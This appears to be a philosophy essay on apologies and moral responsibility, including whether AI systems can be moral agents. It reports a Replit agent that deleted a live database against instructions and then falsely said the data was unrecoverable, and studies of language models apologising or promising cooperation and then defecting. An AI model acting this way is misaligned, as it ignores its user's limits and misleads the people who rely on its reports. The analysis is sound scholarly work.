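The three philosophers also worked with a psychologist, researchers at IBM and other philosophers on *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of what users want (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025). They showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a woman called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would say the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot invents a research paper, and in the third it gets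 the time of a booking wrong.

Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory apology also included how the mistake happened, and the empathic one began with "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the trouble the mistake might cause. After each apology, the chatbot corrected its mistake in the same way.

Across 1,326 choices, participants liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least. They had the same preferences about the booking. With the invented paper, none of the differences was reliable. In the conversation about careers, they preferred the empathic apology, but the explanatory one was not reliably more popular than the rote one. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot had blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Ines might also hear an excuse if Dan explained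 that he had learned his temper in other people's kitchens.

Just over half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, while 61% of those who chose a rote one liked that it was short. Few seem to have thought that the chatbot was really sorry. Participants rated how much control and responsibility chatbots have for what they do at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who thought chatbots had less agency, meaning less ability to think, plan and understand feelings, were more likely to choose the empathic apology. So people can prefer an empathic apology from a machine without believing that the machine feels anything.

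The study measured which apologies participants preferred more than whether an apology helped repair the harm. Participants hadn't suffered from the mistakes themselves, and Alice thanked the chatbot whichever apology they chose. In real life, a chatbot's mistake may be harder to correct than a wrong booking time, and what the chatbot does after apologising then matters much more.

### Apologising and then defecting

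Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied this with four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Pairs of agents running on the same model played a prisoner's dilemma in which they tried to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets none and its partner gets 10.

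The researchers first told the agents how the previous round had gone, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each agent decided whether to apologise and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. It then saw its partner's decision and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The researchers used three versions of the penalties and various invented histories, for a total of 8,160 games.

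GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised when they had defected and rarely when they hadn't. In games where the agents also learned about an earlier round, GPT-5.5 was 95 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, Gemini was 97 points more likely, and Claude was only 14 points more likely. Mistral, by contrast, was 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited than after exploiting its partner.

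The models also differed in how often they cooperated after exploiting their partner and apologising. Gemini cooperated in 99% of the following rounds, GPT-5.5 in 96%, Claude in 73% and Mistral in 48%. Claude cooperated in only 41% of such rounds when it hadn't apologised, so its apology was useful evidence that it would cooperate. Mistral's apology could mislead its partner, because after both agents had defected, it cooperated in 49% of rounds if it had apologised and in 94% if it hadn't.

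The reasons the models gave were no better a guide to what happened next. When Claude had exploited its partner and said that it wanted to repair trust, both agents cooperated in about 74% of the next rounds, compared with about 23% when Mistral gave the same reason.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Ohtsubo and Watanabe found in 2009 that people tend to judge an apology as more sincere when the speaker makes a sacrifice to offer it, and the simulations of guilt suggest why this would be sensible. The table shows what happened in the 30 games per model in which an agent had exploited its partner. The last three columns cover only the games in which the agent offered compensation.

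| Model | Games with compensation | Average points taken over | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 behaved most like someone making amends. Mistral compensated its partner every time but then defected in 12 of the 30 games, and its partner almost never forgave it. Claude's compensation seems to have been a bad sign if anything, since both agents cooperated after 3 of its 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of its 16 without. Gemini apologised without compensation in the other 22 games and cooperated in all of them, but its partner, another copy of the same model, defected in 18.

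Some apparent hypocrisy may be confusion. In one game, Claude apologised, took over two points and suggested that both agents choose the option that meant defecting, so that they would "both do better". Both then chose it. Claude had kept its word but had apparently misread the game. In some other games, Claude and Mistral each promised to cooperate and then defected, which is a different failing.

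Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that the agents chose whether to apologise and pay, so the results don't show that doing either caused anyone to cooperate. They also don't claim to have measured remorse, and they could hardly have done so. The agents hadn't wronged anyone, since the researchers had simply told them that they had defected, and the compensation had no later effect because the game ended with the next choice. A more revealing test would have an agent do the harm itself and then have to give up something it otherwise protected in order to repair it. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's apologies without a record of how it behaves after making them.

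### A deleted database

AI agents have also written admissions of fault after causing real damage. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand executives and companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored his instructions, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". Lemkin published the exchange.

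This apology meets Smith's standards better than many human apologies do. The agent admitted what it had done, didn't blame anyone else and didn't play down the harm. But it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he later found that he could. A remorseful person in its position would presumably have looked hard for a way to undo the damage before saying there wasn't one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised too, and the company began separating its customers' live databases from the ones its agent used for development. Masad's apology could do more for Lemkin because Masad could make a repetition less likely.

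The agent's claim that it had panicked is weak evidence of panic, since it may only have been writing what a person who had deleted a database would write. Its internal activity would be better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion patterns in Claude, including one for "guilty", so researchers can check whether that pattern is active when the model cheats or covers something up. But Claude uses the same patterns for itself and for others, so this activity might only mean that the model had recognised a situation in which people feel guilty.

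Steering could help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could let a model damage one project while somebody else damages another equally badly, allow the model to repair either, and turn the "guilty" pattern up or down. If the pattern works like guilt, turning it up should make the model more likely to admit the damage it did and repair it, even when nobody would otherwise find out. It should also make the model repair its own damage first. If turning the pattern up only makes the model write longer apologies, Ines would have no more reason to accept one from the chat system than from a recorded message.

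## Whether responsibility needs emotion that is felt

The drugged driver could acknowledge a wrong without pain, but perhaps only because he had once been able to feel remorse. A better test would be an agent that had never felt moral emotion. People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy, and many have been like this since childhood. A company may feel nothing, though its employees have feelings. A moral zombie would do everything people do in moral matters but feel nothing.

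### What people with psychopathy understand

Psychologists usually assess psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, shallow emotion, lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. High scorers can often say which acts others consider wrong. It is less clear whether they understand why those acts are wrong or only know which ones get people into trouble.

Researchers have tested this using the distinction psychologists draw between moral rules, such as not hitting, and conventional rules, such as not talking in class. Most children can tell the two apart before they start school. They think talking in class is wrong only if the teacher has a rule against it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts.

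In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to twenty men in British secure hospitals, ten of whom counted as psychopaths on Hare's checklist. Unlike the other ten, the psychopaths generally did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair thought that signs of distress normally make an attacker stop. He thought children learn from this reaction to treat harm as a special kind of wrong, and that someone without the reaction would never learn to do so.

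But the psychopaths treated conventional rules as moral ones, saying that acts like talking in class would be wrong even if the person in charge allowed them. They didn't treat hitting as a mere convention, which one might expect of people who cared nothing about harm. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned to respect rules, which men in a secure hospital have good reason to do.

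Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in a 2012 study of 109 offenders in prison. They told participants that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asked which ones, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well participants performed, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

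This is the better study, since it had more participants and made it harder for them to fake their answers. But someone could sort the acts correctly just by knowing how other people judge those acts, and a language model would probably do well for the same reason. The results therefore cast doubt on the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones, but they don't show that psychopaths understand why moral rules matter.

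### Whether they are responsible

Suppose that Dan had psychopathy, and that he posted the message about Ines because he enjoyed the thought of her reading it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, endorses Neil Levy's view that people like this are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not to blame for being that way. In *The Trouble with Psychopaths* (2011), Gary Watson thought that psychopaths' acts are attributable to them because their malice is really their own. But he denied that they are accountable, because other people's demands have no authority for them and they can make such demands on others only manipulatively.

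On Matthew Talbert's view, Ines could still aptly resent this Dan, because he treats her humiliation as no reason to stop. Someone on Levy's side might answer that if grass turned out to suffer when people walk on it, nobody would accuse walkers of having shown contempt for it, because they had no way to see its suffering as a reason to stop. Talbert can reply that the walkers didn't know about the suffering, whereas Dan knows about Ines's and enjoys it. This reply works well for cruelty but less well for indifference, because a man who had never been able to see why anyone's pain should matter to him would be more like the walkers than like the Dan who gloats.

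David Shoemaker gives different answers for different kinds of responsibility. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) explains that Shoemaker distinguishes responsibility for one's character, for one's judgments about reasons, and for one's regard for others. On his view, a man with psychopathy may have a cruel character, and people can fittingly despise him for it. But he isn't accountable, because he lacks the capacity for the regard that angry blame demands. This explains why people are torn about such cases, though it also means Ines would have to give up her resentment and settle for contempt.

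Even if Levy, Watson and Shoemaker are right, the missing feeling may not be what exempts him. Semler points out that psychopaths might understand morality and simply be bad moral agents. If they are exempt, the reason could be wider problems in governing themselves rationally. They also feel a great deal, including pain, pleasure and anger. Véliz accepts this, since she thinks that being able to feel is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests that a dulled sense of pain may contribute to indifference.

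Elisa Aaltola finds stronger support for the need for felt emotion by comparing psychopathy with autism. People with psychopathy are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling. On the account Aaltola uses, autistic people tend to share others' feelings but have more difficulty working them out. Since autistic people are moral agents, she concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler replies that an agent could work out what others feel without sharing it and still have all the information it needed to decide well.

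Human cases can't settle whether responsibility needs felt emotion, because people who lack the feeling usually lack its effects too. A man who isn't upset by other people's distress also tends not to notice it, remember it or change his plans because of it. If he isn't accountable, the reason could be either the missing feeling or the missing effects.

### What a company can feel

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and led to a spill of nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes how people in New Orleans were furious with BP, which operated the rig, but struggled to find a target for their anger. Many boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott mostly hurt small business owners.

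People can be angry with a company's executives, but the case is harder when the company does wrong and none of its members is to blame. Suppose Dan's restaurant belongs to a chain. One committee tells managers to record anything that might affect a cook's work. Another lets staff see one another's records so that they can cover for colleagues who are ill. Each committee acts reasonably on what it knows, but together their rules reveal Ines's drinking problem to the whole kitchen. Philosophers who believe in corporate agency would say that the chain may have wronged her, even if nobody in it did.

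Michael McKenna, who compares blame to a turn in a conversation, doubts that a company could take part in one. On his view, an agent is a fitting target of resentment only if it can understand what resentment expresses and reply in kind, which requires emotional capacities that companies lack. He allows that people can make a company pay damages, but he thinks they can't blame the company itself, as opposed to the people in it.

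In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) try to show that companies can do what McKenna asks. They start with belief and desire, using an imaginary company, Acme, that makes industrial chemicals and is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Acme plans a new product because it expects it to sell, and would change the plan if the environmentally friendly version proved ruinously expensive. It keeps its commitments roughly consistent and acts on them even when its employees don't share them or have never heard of them. Björnsson and Hess conclude that these commitments belong to Acme and do everything that beliefs, desires and intentions have to do in a rational agent.

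They then treat guilt the same way. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) lists the features they look for in a guilty company. Such a company believes it is responsible, concentrates on its own failures and directs something like anger at itself. It is also disposed to submit to others, make amends, do penance and change whatever led to the wrong. The restaurant chain might officially find that it had betrayed Ines's trust and keep the failure on its board's agenda. It might accept her criticism without involving lawyers, pay her, and rewrite both rules. Indignation would work similarly. If a supplier cheated its own workers, the chain might judge the supplier had done wrong, keep attention on the wrong and confront the supplier, even if doing so harmed the chain's own interests.

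A company with a state that worked like guilt would keep making amends after the newspapers lost interest, whereas a company that only wanted to protect its reputation would stop. Björnsson and Hess argue that if this approach shows that companies have states equivalent to beliefs and desires, it also shows that they can have states equivalent to guilt and indignation. They admit that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the whole approach.

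### The people inside the company

The natural objection is that the chain's employees do the feeling. Someone at the meeting winces on hearing about Ines, and without employees who react this way the chain would never have noticed that it had done wrong. LeBar (2019) stresses that Björnsson and Hess need the collective itself, not its members, to have the relevant properties.

They can answer that a company and its members can each have guilt without the other. Every employee might feel terrible about Ines while the chain does nothing, because its procedures give their feelings no effect. Or the chain might do everything right because bored officials follow a well-designed complaints procedure. In that case, the chain's guilt leads to the right response even though nobody feels it.

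But the procedure was well designed because people who could feel had written it. They knew what it is like to have a secret exposed, so they knew what to look for. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also treats human members as important, but for a different reason. Like Hakli and Mäkelä, he compares the way designers fix an artificial agent's beliefs and desires to manipulation. A company avoids this problem because its members make its choices and are free to choose. A machine generally does not avoid it, though Courtenage allows that one with a sufficiently loose design might. His argument concerns control more than emotion, but it also implies that a responsible company is a poor model for a responsible machine.

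Suppose the chain replaced its members, one at a time, with programs that did exactly what those members had done. If the chain's guilt consists in how it works, the chain would be just as guilty at the end. If the chain was responsible only because somebody in it could be appalled, it would stop being responsible at some point, although an outsider would notice no difference. The first answer follows more naturally from Björnsson and Hess's approach. We can't use existing companies to check whether it is right, because all of them contain people who feel.

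Someone who accepts the first answer might still think that something is missing. Semler considers an oil spill for which no individual is to blame. People can fine the company and make it review its safety procedures, but she thinks they also want someone to feel bad about the spill, and the company can't feel bad. Shoemaker explains the frustration over BP by saying that responsibility takes several forms. A company can be capable of acting in a blameworthy way but lack what it takes to be a proper target of angry blame.

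### From sentience to accountability

Véliz argues that an agent with no feelings at all could not be responsible in any sense that matters. She is mainly interested in sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself and must be accountable to others.
2. Both require it to respond to moral reasons.
3. To respond to moral reasons, it must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone, and care about this.
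4. Only a being that has felt pleasure or pain can understand and care in this way.
5. Moral zombies and algorithms have never felt either.
6. So they are not moral agents.

Véliz reaches the first two steps by going through eight things philosophers have meant by "autonomy". Most of them have little to do with being a moral agent. For example, someone who distrusts her own convictions and copies other people is not very authentic, but she can still do wrong. Véliz keeps two of the eight, governing oneself and responding to reasons, because people need both to be accountable.

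The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Véliz imagines someone asking a moral zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason it was given. She doesn't think people need to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has some idea of what pain is like, whereas a being that had felt nothing would have no experience to draw on.

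Véliz also argues, following David Hume, that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, so a moral agent needs sentiments too. When people consider hurting someone, they may flinch at the memory of being hurt themselves. She says an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list with numbers for their importance. For example, the program that tracked orders in Dan's kitchen stored the importance of pleasing customers as 0.8 and would have stored 0.1 in the same way.

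Véliz also offers signs that existing algorithms don't respond to reasons. Some algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms don't consider whether this is right, and they can't resign. Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models have weakened this contrast, since a user can sometimes change a model's answer by pointing out whom it would hurt. Véliz could reply that the model is still following its training and that the harm doesn't matter to it, but her argument would then depend directly on the claim about sentience instead of on evidence that algorithms can't be persuaded.

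Her worry about rules has held up better. A programmer might try to stop a machine from hurting people by telling it never to make anyone cry, but then it would not vaccinate children. She could add an exception for vaccines, and then others, but the machine would still be pursuing a substitute for morality. Nobody writes such rules into a language model, but its developers reward it for answers that score well, and a high score is also a substitute, with sycophancy as one result.

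Véliz also warns that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but it doesn't show that no machine could be responsible. Two parties can also be to blame for the same thing. If the restaurant's owner had encouraged Dan to humiliate his staff, both would have wronged Ines.

### Semler's reply

Semler thinks a moral agent needs four capacities: to act intentionally, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons, and to understand morality. She argues that each could exist without phenomenal consciousness.

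To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this does not feel like anything. Desires often do come with a feeling, but a teacher can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Many philosophers define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action.

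Moral concepts might seem to need feeling more than other concepts do. Raffaele Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours. The device lets her say which things are red, but Rodogno thinks she can't fully grasp why red should excite people or blue calm them. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red and can learn how colours affect other people. Similarly, an agent that has never been in pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do and how, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know what it ought to do.

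Semler divides responding to moral reasons into noticing what matters, treating it as a reason, and being able to change one's decision because of it. Suppose a man's fastest route home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to take a longer one because of it. A feeling might help with each of these, but Semler thinks other processes could do the same job. People often work out what they should do without feeling any desire to do it, and sometimes while strongly wanting to do the opposite.

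Semler's account of understanding relies on abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a new case. She thinks these abilities require reasoning rather than feeling. She also doubts that people understand others by extending their own experience. Having been sad, for example, doesn't entitle someone to claim to understand depression. Nobody knows what suffering feels like to an octopus, but people can see why it would be wrong to cause it.

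Semler concedes that all her examples involve people who have felt something, so the examples can't refute Véliz's claim that one needs some experience of pleasure or pain to begin with. But Semler can fairly ask how a little experience helps so much. If a person whose worst pain was a headache can understand why torture is wrong, most of her understanding must come from something other than her own pain.

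Véliz's best answer may be that even a headache teaches someone what it is for a feeling to be bad. A being that had never felt anything would know that people avoid pain, much as it would know that the north poles of two magnets repel each other. It could predict both, but it might not see why avoiding pain makes sense. Semler would reply that people have desires and magnets don't, and that an agent can treat the frustration of a desire as a reason without having felt frustrated. This reply shows that the agent could tell people from magnets. I think the hardest question in the dispute is whether it would then understand why hurting people is wrong, or only know that it is.

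### Motivation and blame

Semler's answer to the argument about motivation is less convincing at first. She points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and concludes that moral motivation can't depend on the prospect of feeling good. But Véliz doesn't need that theory, because a woman who helps a stranger out of sympathy may be moved by a feeling without helping in order to have one.

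Semler also says that a being without consciousness could simply desire that others do well. This answer is better if desires are whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Hume may also support Véliz less than he seems to. He thought that some passions, including kindness to children, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Véliz could insist that only creatures with violent passions have calm ones. That is true of people, but she would have to explain why it must be true of every agent.

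Semler thinks an artificial agent with all four capacities would be responsible for its wrongs. But people could not hold it responsible in all the ways they hold one another responsible, because it could not feel guilt or suffer in return for what it did. She says that if an artificial mechanic unfairly put a customer at the back of the queue, the customer might be satisfied with compensation. But if a military commander wrongly sent soldiers into a hopeless battle, people would expect the commander to feel the weight of that decision. Semler concludes that people have reason to prefer a human commander, even if a machine would be a moral agent and decide just as well. She would keep artificial agents off juries for similar reasons.

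Semler assumes for the sake of argument that only conscious beings can be wronged. She accepts that nobody could then wrong an artificial agent by punishing it for something it hadn't done, so people could punish it in whatever way produced the best results. The agent therefore seems responsible in only a weak sense. Watson and Wallace tie accountability to fairness, but if no sanction could be unfair to the machine, its guilt or innocence would make no difference to how people may treat it. Semler could avoid this by allowing that people can wrong a being that isn't conscious, for instance by frustrating its desires, but then she would have to give up the claim that people may treat it as they like.

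### Which premises the two sides need

Véliz must assume that understanding harm consists partly in having felt it, while Semler must assume that understanding consists in what an agent can do with what it knows. A moral zombie can do whatever people can do but has never felt anything, so by definition it understands morality on Semler's premise and lacks that understanding on Véliz's. The example therefore can't show which premise is right. Semler makes her premise more attractive by describing a zombie that explains why its act was wrong and offers its victim compensation, but Véliz already knew that a zombie would do these things.

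Véliz and Semler also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Véliz starts from a practical need to know whom to hold to account when things go wrong. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, and allows that some ways of holding people to account require feeling. She concedes that her argument won't persuade those who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, treat emotions as central to responsibility. She is also arguing against a slightly different view from Véliz's, that moral agents must be conscious. A being that saw colours but had never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious, but it would fail Véliz's test.

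Semler and Véliz also agree about the machines that people now use. Semler argues in her thesis that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack real beliefs and desires and have very little moral competence. Some later findings about the internal workings of language models may bear on this, but both would tell Ines to look to the people responsible for the chat system. They would disagree only about a machine with every capacity on Semler's list, which nobody has built.

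### Looser notions of moral agency

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by setting weaker conditions for moral agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended what they called "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. It doesn't need feelings or any other mental states.

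Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" and "responsible" in an unusual way. For them, an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. By "accountable" they don't mean that anyone could fairly resent the agent or demand an apology from it. They think people can respond to a harmful program by modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems or deleting it.

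Véliz objects that this changes the subject. Morality is about evaluating what agents do, so calling something a moral agent already implies that people can praise or blame it. Floridi and Sanders could reply that an investigator has to find out which program leaked Ines's secret before anyone can ask about blame. This is true, but the investigator could just as well call the program the cause of the leak rather than a moral agent.

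Semler has a better way to separate doing wrong from being to blame. She thinks some agents can act wrongly without being accountable. Her example is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious intellectual disability and kills a woman without meaning to. Such an agent must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts, so a program that merely causes harm doesn't qualify.

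Gogoshin keeps the link between moral agency and blame, but argues that blame requires less than philosophers suppose. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, so he keeps his next promise. He may have learned only to avoid resentment, rather than to respect promises. Gogoshin thinks that because people can't see one another's reasons, they actually require only good behaviour of one another. She concludes that a robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet this standard and be a morally responsible member of the community, though it would lack full moral autonomy.

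Excuses make this hard to accept. If the man had missed the move because a car had hit him, he would still have failed to do what he promised, but his friend's resentment would disappear. People have to judge one another's intentions from behaviour, as doctors judge diseases from symptoms, but that doesn't mean they are judging only the behaviour. If the owner told Ines that the chat system was a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, this would mean only that it had caused the harm and might need fixing, which she already knew.
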